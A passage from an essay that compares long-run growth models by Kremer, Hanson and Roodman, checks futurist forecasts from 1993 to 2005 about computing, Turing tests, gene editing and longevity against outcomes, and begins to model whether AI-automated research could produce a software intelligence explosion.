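*gp*/(1 − α)

which is proportional to the population itself, as von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed.

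Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth per year, and this relation accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. If it had held after 1990, the population would have become infinite in about 2026. Kremer did not predict this, because he expected people to have fewer children as they became richer, and a fuller version of his model includes that effect.

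He also found a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by the time European ships reconnected them around 1500.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
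| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 |

The five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australia had boomerangs and spear-throwers, and Tasmania had neither. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculated that the two rankings would match by chance only once in 120 times.

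This is good evidence that isolation holds small populations back, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Large landmasses also tend to have more plants and animals worth domesticating, and five cases are not enough to separate the effect of that advantage from the effect of having more inventors. Kremer also used the model to calculate population densities, which he admitted needed "heroic assumptions", and its result for the Americas was only about a sixth of their estimated population.

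### Hanson's three eras

The economist Robin Hanson thought history looked more like a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he used figures for world output instead of population. Most of them came from DeLong (1998), who took Kremer's population figures and estimated income per person from how fast population grew.

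Hanson fitted several exponential curves to 54 data points from two million BC onwards. His preferred version, revised in 2000, has three eras, each with its own doubling time:

| Era | Output doubles every | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The date for industry looks odd because Hanson's curve moves gradually from farming to industry. In 2000 the economy was still doubling only about every 15 years, and he expected growth to speed up further.

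This model had an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best single hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. The model fit better partly because Hanson could adjust eight numbers to match the data, while a hyperbola of von Foerster's type has only three.

Each new era had grown well over a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson calculated that after another jump of similar size, output would double every one to three weeks. His estimates of when the jump would come were 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120, depending on which past era he used as a guide and how he measured its length. He concluded that a dramatic change within a century was likely if the pattern continued, but acknowledged that the economy might instead be approaching its limits.

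Hanson also checked what his method would have predicted in 1900. His preferred model would have forecast a 22-fold increase in output over the twentieth century, but the actual increase was 37-fold. It would also have put the full arrival of industry around 2060 rather than 2020, so he warned that his dates were less reliable than his growth rates. But growth has since been slower than his curve implies. The curve has the world economy growing by nearly 6 per cent a year at the midpoint between farming and industry, whereas world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of less than 4 per cent a year.

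### Roodman's median date of 2047

The most careful statistical work on the question is Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Earlier researchers had drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated every departure from it as an error. Roodman wanted to account for how a shock, such as a plague, changes everything that follows, so he used a kind of mathematics that economists use to price financial options, in which chance affects a quantity at every moment.

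His model makes the growth rate of the world economy the sum of three parts:

growth rate = *sY*ᴮ + δ + random shocks

*Y* is world output, *s* measures how strongly output feeds back into growth, and δ is a constant that allows for wear and loss. *B* matters most, because a larger economy grows faster if *B* is above zero. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55 using figures from 10,000 BC to 2019, which means that each doubling of output raises the first part of the growth rate by about 46 per cent.

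The fitted model gave a chance of only about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that the economy would never reach infinity, although he had hoped that the random shocks would make infinity merely possible. The median date for reaching it was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. When he included older data or used yearly figures after 1950, the median ranged from 2041 to 2060.

Roodman also fitted the model to the data up to each of several dates and compared its predictions for the next date with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted from earlier history. The four most recent values, all since 1990, were unusually low. A smooth curve with his value of *B* that reaches infinity in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019 and 8.6 per cent in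 2026, but the world economy has been growing at roughly 3 per cent.

Roodman did not believe output could become infinite, since the time new ideas take to spread would alone prevent it in any real economy. When he added natural resources to a related model and let the economy use them up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded more modestly that human society is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and might boom or crash. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Johansen and Sornette had similarly obtained a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as the sign of an abrupt change to a different kind of growth.

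### What the ancient figures can bear

All these curves depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Roodman used published error ranges of 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC. For AD 1, Kremer's main source gives a population of 170 million, while the midpoint of another historian's range is 300 million. The lists are not independent, because their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures.

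Ancient output is even more uncertain. Roodman estimated output in 10,000 BC by multiplying a guess of 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. For many later dates, he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. As he pointed out, this assumption makes income per person fall slightly after the Black Death, when historians think survivors in Europe became richer.

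Roodman tested whether such errors matter by raising all the old figures and then lowering them. The median date moved by only three or four years, which shows that the general level of the figures is not important. But each time he shifted them all in the same direction, so we can learn little from the test about errors in *when* growth sped up.

The timing matters because a single jump can look like steady acceleration. If an economy grew at 0.05 per cent a year for ten thousand years and then at 3 per cent a year after 1800, it would be larger in the period when it grew faster. A statistician would then find that growth rises with size, even if size had no effect on growth.

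Kremer answered that population growth had also increased before 1800, from less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC to 0.037 per cent from then until AD 1 and 0.073 per cent from AD 1 to 1600. But his table also implies that population grew by about 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 200 BC, twice as fast as in the following sixteen centuries, when there were more people to have ideas. Wars and plagues explain some of this, but a law that holds only when they are averaged out over two thousand years is of little use for predicting the next fifty.

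The pattern is simpler for living standards, where an ordinary person would have noticed one great acceleration rather than a continuous one. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) starts from the fact that living standards hardly rose for thousands of years and then increased dramatically in less than two centuries.

The evidence is therefore strong that growth is far faster now than it was in the Stone Age or the Middle Ages, but it can't show whether the change was smooth. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats both smooth acceleration and a series of separate eras as possible. The choice affects any forecast, because a smooth curve can be extended to estimate when the next acceleration will come. If history consists of eras, there have been only two jumps between them, which is too few to predict the date of a third.

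### Signs of a slowdown

Growth in the richest countries has not accelerated for a long time. American output per person has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, and the growth rate shows no clear upward trend. Kurzweil's 2001 forecast implied that the economy would be growing by 14 per cent a year by 2020. In the ten years before the pandemic, the American economy grew by 2 to 3 per cent a year.

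Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that progress had already peaked. American output per hour of work grew by about 2.8 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970, but only 1.6 per cent between 1970 and 2014. He attributed the earlier growth to inventions that could happen only once, including electric power, the car and running water. Computers and the internet raised growth again for about ten years from the mid-1990s, and then it fell back. Nordmann makes the same point by comparing his own life with his grandmother's.

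In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner calculated that the rate of innovation per person had peaked in 1873 and fallen ever since. He took about 7,200 innovations from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. He concluded that technology had reached 85 per cent of its economic limit and would reach 95 per cent in 2038.

His measure probably undercounts recent inventions, because historians need time to see which ones are important. More seriously, it counts ideas per head, but progress depends on the total number, since an idea benefits everyone who hears of it. The world had about five times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so the rate per head could have fallen by four-fifths without any drop in the total.

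Falling output per inventor is still a problem if the supply of inventors runs out. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the decline in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, adjusted for researchers' pay. Moore's law had continued at about the same pace since the early 1970s, but chip companies needed more than 18 times as many researchers to maintain it. Each researcher's contribution had fallen by about 7 per cent a year, roughly halving every decade. They also found declines in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

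This result adds the growing difficulty that Kurzweil's equations left out. It also shows that progress can follow a smooth exponential curve while the effort needed to sustain it grows. It does not show that progress is about to stop, because effort has so far grown fast enough to offset the difficulty.

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has replied to the pessimists for years. They often say that people have picked the low-hanging fruit, and he answers that science keeps building taller ladders. In the seventeenth century the telescope and the microscope let scientists see things nobody had known to look for. Mokyr thinks fast computers and gene sequencing now do the same, and make a burst of invention more likely than a decline. He also thinks output figures miss much of what new technology gives people, since a free map on a phone adds almost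 nothing to measured production.

Mokyr is right that new tools have revived research before, and a trend in researchers' output cannot rule out that another could do so again. But Bloom and his colleagues' figures cover decades in which scientists acquired computers, the internet and cheap gene sequencing. These tools did not stop the decline, though it might have been worse without them.

Recent productivity figures do not settle the matter. The American government's first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 showed output per hour growing at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent. The increase from a year earlier was 1.9 per cent, a little above Gordon's average for the years after 1970 and well below his average for the half century before. In 2025 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1 per cent in total over ten years. He based this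 on studies of what AI could do in about 2023, so his figure is a poor guide to the effect of later systems.

The record since about 1970 shows steady growth, with no spike and, as yet, no plateau, though sustaining that growth has taken more and more research. McKibben and Kurzweil announced a spike more than thirty years after world population growth had peaked, when world output was already rising more slowly than a continued acceleration required. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* argues that people should expect at least exponential growth. By that standard, growth over the past fifty years has been modestly disappointing, but it has not stopped.

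### What could restart the acceleration

For most of history, Kremer's two assumptions reinforced each other, as better technology fed more people and more people had more ideas. This feedback ended when families stopped having more children as they grew richer. Rich countries have since kept up their growth by moving a larger share of their workers into research. Poorer countries can do the same for decades, but this source of growth is limited because the share cannot exceed 100%.

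Jones worked out what happens then, in a version of the model that Kremer also discusses. Let φ measure how existing technology affects the search for more. It is negative if past discoveries make new ones harder. In the long run, technology grows at the rate

*n*/(1 − φ)

where *n* is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Bloom and his colleagues' figures for the whole American economy make 1 − φ about 3.1. If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, technology improves by about 1.3 per cent. If the number stops growing, so in the end does technology. With a stable or shrinking population and no substitute for human researchers, the plateau that Modis expected would therefore arrive eventually, though gradually and without any fixed ceiling.

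Readers can use Roodman's paper to work out what would restore the loop. In his illustrative economy, output depends on technology, labour, capital and skills, and people reinvest part of the output in all four. Growth then accelerates without limit as long as φ is above −9. Roodman calculated a φ of about −3 from Bloom and his colleagues' data, which is lower than the figure above because he measured research in money rather than in researchers. Growth can therefore accelerate without limit even if ideas get much harder to find.

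Labour has stopped responding to output since families became smaller. With labour fixed, the same equations give an explosion only if φ is above about −1.6. The estimate of −3 is below this threshold but above the earlier one, so the model gives an explosion only if an economy can use its output to make more labour.

Machines that did people's work would make that possible, because a company could then build workers as it builds factories. Coefficient Giving's (formerly Open Philanthropy's) *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* adds that an economy of human workers could hardly double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in birth rates, a limit that might not apply to machines.

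The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that a small change in one assumption can reverse what such models predict. If returns to the inputs that people can accumulate are slightly below a critical value, growth settles down, and if they are slightly above it, output accelerates towards infinity. Roodman's illustrative economy is less sensitive. With φ at −3, growth begins to explode once machines can supply about half of what labour contributes, so a small error in either number would not usually change whether growth explodes.

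But the model also assumes that machine labour can always make up for scarce human labour, so the remaining human work never becomes a bottleneck. If some essential task still needs people, such as running a clinical trial or approving a power station, that task will limit the rest. The acceleration would then last only until machines had done everything else.

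## How the predictions of 1993 to 2005 have turned out

Many of the forecasts made by McKibben and the futurists named a device or a date, and enough time has passed to compare a good number of them with what happened. Growth figures cannot show whether they were right about particular inventions.

| Who | Forecast | Date given | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | $1,000 buys a brain's worth of processing | 2020s | Roughly on time |
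| Kurzweil, 2001 | The same, for a brain 200 times as powerful | About 2023 | Late |
| Moravec, 1999 | General-purpose robots comparable to lizards | 2010 | Late |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | A machine passes for a person in conversation | 2029 | True of short conversations |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Undecided |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Life expectancy rises by over a year every year | 2011 | False |
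| Kurzweil, 2001 | Robots the size of blood cells scan the brain | About 2030 | No such robots yet |
| McKibben, 2003 | Parents engineer their children's genes | Soon | Three edited children, none known to be enhanced |
| Angier, 2003 | Designer babies are not close | None | Mostly right |

### Kurzweil's score, by Kurzweil and by others

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. His *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) reviewed 147 predictions for 2009. He marked 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a year or two. Together these make up 86 per cent of the total. He marked 17 as partly correct and three as wrong.

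Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and published it in 2013 as *Assessing Kurzweil*. A companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, explains the method. Armstrong split the predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on Less Wrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and on a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each worked through the statements in a random order, rating them true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. One volunteer rated all 172 statements, while another rated only ten.

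The nine made 531 ratings, of which 42 per cent were true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, was harsher: 30 per cent of its ratings were true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. Armstrong called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

The graders read the predictions differently, and this explains more of the gap than lateness does. Kurzweil had written that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and he marked this correct because he counted music players and cameras as portable computers. He also counted phones in shirt pockets and iPods pinned to blouses as computers embedded in clothing and jewellery. Armstrong told his judges to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt. Lateness explains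 little of the gap because Armstrong allowed two extra years, until 2011, and Kurzweil's own score would still have been 78 per cent without his near misses.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* discusses Kurzweil's 2005 claim that computers would disappear by 2010. By then, chips were hidden inside cars, phones and kitchen appliances, but millions of people still spent the day in front of a computer, so Kurzweil and his critics could both claim to be right.

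The score also depends on how a grader divides the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be used for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, so a forecast that most people would call wrong scored 50 per cent. Someone who requires every part of a prediction to be true will give much lower marks. *Futurist predictions*, an essay by the programmer Dan Luu, gives Kurzweil 7 per cent. Luu took the predictions from a Wikipedia list cited in an article that praised Kurzweil's record.

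Futurists who grade their own forecasts tend to report high accuracy. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, Andy Hines reports that 66 per cent of his forecasts from the 1990s were correct and another 22 per cent essentially correct, a total slightly above Kurzweil's.

Armstrong's 42 per cent is probably the most useful of these figures, because the judges had no stake in the result and worked from written instructions. But the judges were few and self-selected, and some may not have known what technology was already on sale. A forecaster can also raise the score with safe predictions, and several forecasts that depend on faster chips will succeed or fail together. There is no good baseline either. Nobody asked ordinary readers in 1999 to predict 2009, so we can't say how much better Kurzweil did than they would have.

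Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecidable, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false. These concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and artificial touch that feels completely real. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

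Some readers thought that Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 had largely come true by 2019. If so, he might be about ten years early every time. His predictions for 2019 should then look mostly right in 2029, and the singularity he forecast in 2005 for 2045 would come in 2055. Or he might expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does, which would move those dates to 2039 and 2085. Armstrong doubted that the errors follow any such rule, and suspected that most people's 1999 predictions for 2019 would have been a lot worse than Kurzweil's.

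### Moravec's cheap computer and Vinge's window

Moravec put the brain's processing power at 100 trillion instructions per second and expected a computer that fast to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card, the GeForce RTX 5080, for $999. It performs about 56 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations per second, a little over half of Moravec's figure if one operation counts as one instruction. It exceeds his figure when it uses the less precise arithmetic of AI programs. The card reaches these speeds only on work that splits into thousands of parallel parts, but the brain also works in parallel.

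So Moravec's date was good. By Kurzweil's higher estimate of the brain's computing power, the same card is about 350 times too slow, two years after the date Kurzweil gave. The card also falls short on memory. Moravec thought the brain stored about 100 million megabytes, and the card has 16,000.

Moravec predicted less accurately what the hardware would lead to. He expected human-level programs to appear only once computers were cheap, but OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, according to Altman, because one trained program can serve millions of customers. Language programs therefore arrived before their developers could run them on a $1,000 machine.

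The robots Hans Moravec predicted are late. He expected general-purpose robots comparable in intelligence to lizards by 2010 and to mice by 2020. Robot vacuum cleaners were common by then, but each could do only one job. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid home robot, and said a human operator would control it remotely during chores it had not yet learned.

In 1993, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. When that period ended in 2023, chatbots could write faster than any person but made mistakes that few adults would make. He expected superhuman intelligence itself to arrive between 2005 and 2030, which leaves about four years.

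Of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, the computer has advanced furthest. Neuralink first put its implant into a person in January 2024, and the paralysed patient used it to move a cursor. The implant restored an ability he had lost but did not make him more intelligent than other people. Biological improvement of the intellect has hardly begun. Clemmensen and Yudkowsky made bolder predictions of a singularity in 2006 and 2021 respectively, and both dates passed without one. More's range of 2020 to 2100 is too wide to test yet.

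### The bet on the Turing test

In 2002 Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The money, with interest, will go to the winner's chosen charity. Kapor thought that a machine without a body or human experiences could not fool a clever judge who set out to expose it.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets rules that make the test hard. Three judges each interview a computer and three people by text message, spending two hours on each candidate, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the people. This amounts to finishing in the top half of the four, so even a perfect imitation could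 fail this part by chance.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a shorter test in 2025. Each judge had a person on one side of a split screen and an AI program on the other, and five minutes to decide which was the person. The judges were students and paid online volunteers. They took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 per cent of the time, when those programs had been instructed to behave like a particular kind of person. They took ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, for the human 23 per cent of the time.

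Without the instructions, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent. Much of its success therefore came from adopting a convincing style. *PNAS* published a peer-reviewed version of the work in May 2026. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, the researchers also ran a replication with fifteen-minute conversations, still only an eighth of the time the bet allows.

Avraham Rahimov, Orel Zamler and Amos Azaria, in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), objected that participants in the five-minute test took turns as judges and as human candidates, that they earned nothing extra for a right answer, and that nearly a quarter of them failed to spot ELIZA. They also argued that a machine should never score above 50 per cent, because nothing can be more human than a human. A score of 73 per cent does mean that the judges could tell the two apart, since guessing would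 give 50, but they drew the wrong conclusion from the difference. This shows how poor their idea of human conversation was, but they were still fooled.

Rahimov and colleagues ran their own comparison. In a simple version, people chatted with an AI for two minutes and then said whether it was human. In a stricter version, they chatted for five minutes with an AI and a person side by side, and everyone earned a bonus if the judge chose correctly. When the program was told to act human, judges were right 44 per cent of the time in the simple version and 71 per cent in the stricter one. Without such instructions, the figures were 68 and 93 per cent.

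The stricter test clearly helped the judges, but each version had only about 30 to 40 judges, and the program was a very small Llama model, far weaker than GPT-4.5. Even though they could earn a bonus, judges facing the instructed program talked most often about the weather. Rahimov and colleagues also cite a test without a time limit in which people identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97 per cent of the time. That was an older model too, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the extra time.

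In 1950 Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that this was a separate prediction, not a pass mark for his test. GPT-4.5 did much better than he predicted, about 25 years after the date he gave. In September 2026, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reported another pass, in Finland, and asked whether the same model would pass in other societies.

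None of these tests settles the bet, but they make Kurzweil the favourite. Barnett (2020) put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and by October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. His date for machine conversation may well be the best forecast anyone in this dispute made. He also treated passing the test as proof that a machine had the full range of human intelligence, which a few minutes of small talk cannot show.

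### Edited children and edited patients

McKibben doubted that ethical guidelines would keep scientists from engineering children. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a third edited child was born later. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that HIV needs to enter most cells. By his own account, he altered both copies of the gene in only one of the twins.

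This happened fifteen years after *Enough* and supports McKibben's claim that one determined scientist could do it. But the guidelines had some force. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent He to prison for three years. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none that explicitly permitted it. Kurzweil thought nobody could halt such changes, but governments have at least delayed this one for two decades. The delay was easy to justify because the procedure is still unsafe.

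Companies are now trying to change that. Preventive, a San Francisco firm backed by Sam Altman among others, said in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to find out whether embryo editing can be safe. Manhattan Genomics, another American start-up, has similar aims. Both say they want to prevent disease. McKibben expected engineers to start there and then move on to intelligence and temperament.

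Medicine has made more progress with the kind of treatment McKibben accepted, which changes only the patient's own body cells. In November 2023 Britain approved Casgevy, the first treatment based on CRISPR, and the United States followed in December. Doctors remove blood-forming cells from a patient with sickle-cell disease, a laboratory edits them, and the doctors put them back. Casgevy's American list price was $2.2 million. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with an editing drug that they had designed in about six months for his mutation alone.

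Engineering intelligence is much harder than correcting a blood disease. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues studied the genes of about 3 million people and found nearly 4,000 variants linked with years of schooling. Together these predicted only 12 to 16 per cent of the differences in schooling between people. An engineer would have to make many changes, each with a tiny effect and possible side effects, much as Talbott had warned. The race between older and younger siblings that McKibben feared has therefore not begun. But some companies already rank embryos by predicted IQ for parents using IVF, so embryo selection, which McKibben thought societies could use safely, is being applied to intelligence before genetic engineering.

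### Assemblers that did not appear

Nobody has built the molecular assembler that McKibben imagined turning dirt into steak, or the robot the size of a blood cell that Kurzweil needed to scan the brain from the inside.

The dispute over whether assemblers were possible peaked in the year *Enough* was published, when the chemist Richard Smalley and Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made assemblers famous, debated it in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley had said that an assembler's "fingers", being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to all fit around a chemical reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that cells already contain molecular machines, called ribosomes, that build proteins to order.

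Nobody has built an assembler. Smalley would have expected this, but it does not prove him right, since few people received money to try. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems might achieve. Chemists have since folded DNA into chosen shapes, and three chemists won the 2016 Nobel prize for molecular machines. These devices perform simple movements, and none of them makes food.

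The nanotechnology that succeeded was mostly the ordinary kind used to make chips. Kurzweil expected carbon nanotube circuits to be common by 2019, but chipmakers still use silicon.

### Longer lives and frozen bodies

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Anyone who lived to see this would, on average, always have more life ahead. Luu checked the starting figure and found that American life expectancy was rising by only about 0.2 years per year, and the world's by about 0.3. Much of the world's gain came from poorer countries reducing early deaths, so it is weak evidence about how to extend a life that is already long.

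American life expectancy at birth rose from about 77 in 2001 to 79 in 2024, despite a sharp fall during the pandemic. According to *Futurist predictions*, Kurzweil had by 2016 moved his date for unlimited life expectancy to 2029, so he had postponed it by more years than had passed since his earlier prediction.

Biologists can slow ageing in animals. In 2009 they showed that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice by about a tenth, even when the animals started it late in life. No one has yet shown that a treatment does the same in people. The longest documented human life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at 122.

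Cryonics remains a gamble on future medicine. A few hundred people are in storage, mostly in the United States, and nobody has revived any of them or any other frozen mammal of comparable size. Holt mocked the hope of revival within a couple of decades, and that hope has not been fulfilled for anyone who died in 2003. The best results so far are with single organs. In 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota cooled rat kidneys to a glass-like state, stored them for up to 100 days, then warmed them and transplanted them into rats, and the kidneys worked. A brain is harder, because a patient would want to recover memories as well as a working organ.

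### The sceptics' record

Natalie Angier and Stephen Talbott were right that engineers were not about to install desirable traits in children. Holt was right to doubt revival and robots that repair the body. These predictions were easier to get right than Kurzweil's, because at most times most predicted inventions have not yet arrived. A sceptic who says "not soon" about everything will usually be right but will fail to predict any real change.

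The critics did worse on AI. Reviewers in 2003 noted that AI was nowhere near matching a human brain. This was fair at the time, but progress came quickly once researchers had enough computing power and text to train large networks. Jaron Lanier's complaint about software still fits many hand-written programs, but programs that learn from examples have improved a great deal on faster machines. Scott Aaronson's guess in 2008 that human-level AI might be centuries or millennia away has become very hard to defend.

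Alfred Nordmann's doubts about brain implants have proved partly right. The enthusiasts he criticized expected implants to allow communication as fast as speech by 2020, and that did not happen. But in 2023 a team at Stanford reported that a woman with motor neurone disease could communicate through an implant at 62 words per minute, a little under half the speed of ordinary speech. She tried to speak, and a neural network decoded the words from her brain activity. Nordmann was right that faster electronics alone would not be enough, but better software removed the obstacle he had pointed to, the effort of sending each bit.

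### Why computing kept closer to the forecasts

Forecasts about computing have mostly done better than forecasts about bodies and materials. Moravec's hardware date was about right and Kurzweil's date for conversation with machines looks good, but assemblers, enhanced children and rapidly lengthening lives have not arrived. A reader who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 had the same impression of the predictions for 2019. The reader thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, but that many of his software predictions, including speech recognition and translation during ordinary conversation, had come true in the previous few years.

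The evidence for this pattern is limited. Another reader looked for clusters in the 2019 ratings and found none that dominated; the strongest factor accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation. The worst failures, in virtual reality, were also in information technology. But those predictions required more than computation, because engineers still had to invent and manufacture comfortable displays that project images into the eye and equipment that can imitate touch all over the body.

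Kurzweil explained exceptions to the law of accelerating returns by saying that it applies only to information technologies and not, for example, to the number of blades on a razor. Moving or storing a bit takes hardly any material, so engineers can keep making both cheaper. But he also claimed that medicine had just become an information technology, because scientists could now read genes and test treatments in computer simulations.

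The cost of sequencing a human genome fell nearly 200,000-fold, from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Annual approvals of new drugs in the United States only about doubled, from 24 in 2001 to 50 in 2024. Reading DNA became an information technology, but drug approvals did not keep pace because finding out what a change does to a living person still requires trials in people.

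Faster computers, and AI that helps scientists choose better treatments to test, could reduce the number of failed trials, but they can't do much about the time a body takes to respond. To learn whether a drug adds ten years to human life, researchers must follow people for many years or find an early sign that reliably predicts lifespan. They can't know whether an edit made in an embryo is safe until the child, and then that child's children, have grown up. Kurzweil's dates for long life and McKibben's fears about engineered families therefore need a separate timetable from forecasts about AI, and nothing in the record so far suggests that the two timetables are close.

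## Is AI research speeding itself up?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion begins with a machine that can design better machines. For decades no such machine existed, so nobody could measure how much each machine would speed up the design of the next. Leading AI companies now use their own systems to write most of their code and do part of their research, and economists have begun to estimate whether this process could sustain itself.

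### When feedback produces a spike

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of computers. Better software lets those computers do more research, which speeds up progress. But the easiest improvements come first, so each further one takes more work, which slows progress. A number called *r* measures the balance between these effects as the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) treats software as doubled when the improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same computers.

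Take *r* = 1.2. To double the software, the total amount of research must grow to 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, times what it was. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much new research as the one before. But the software doing this research is now twice as good, so the time needed is 1.78/2, or 0.89, of what it was, a fall of about 11 per cent. At *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research and about 19 per cent more time. In general, each doubling takes

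2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling always takes 12 months.

| *r* | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24 months | 57 months | Never |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | After 9.2 years |
| 1.9 | 3.2 months | 19 days | After 3.6 years |

An *r* of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and anything higher gives hyperbolic growth. But if *r* is just above 1, growth is only slightly faster than exponential at first. At 1.2, the first five doublings take about four years, compared with five years if the doubling time stayed constant.

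This rule exaggerates the effect of *r*, because a hundred researchers working at once duplicate some of each other's work and need computers to run their experiments. To allow for this, Davidson and Houlden multiply the exponent by a factor whose median is about 0.3. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling then takes only 3.4 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the number of doublings becomes infinite after 29 years.

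They expect the first doubling to be far shorter, though. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, and that AI able to replace every researcher would immediately speed up progress about eightfold. The first doubling would then take about 11 days, and the formula would reach infinity within a year. They based the eightfold jump partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers implied a tenfold or 28-fold jump depending on how the question was asked. The predicted speed of an explosion in its first year therefore depends at least as much on this guess about the initial jump as on *r*.

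Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to reach a limit, because no software could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. In their model, *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at a ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress then slows. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

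### Is *r* above 1?

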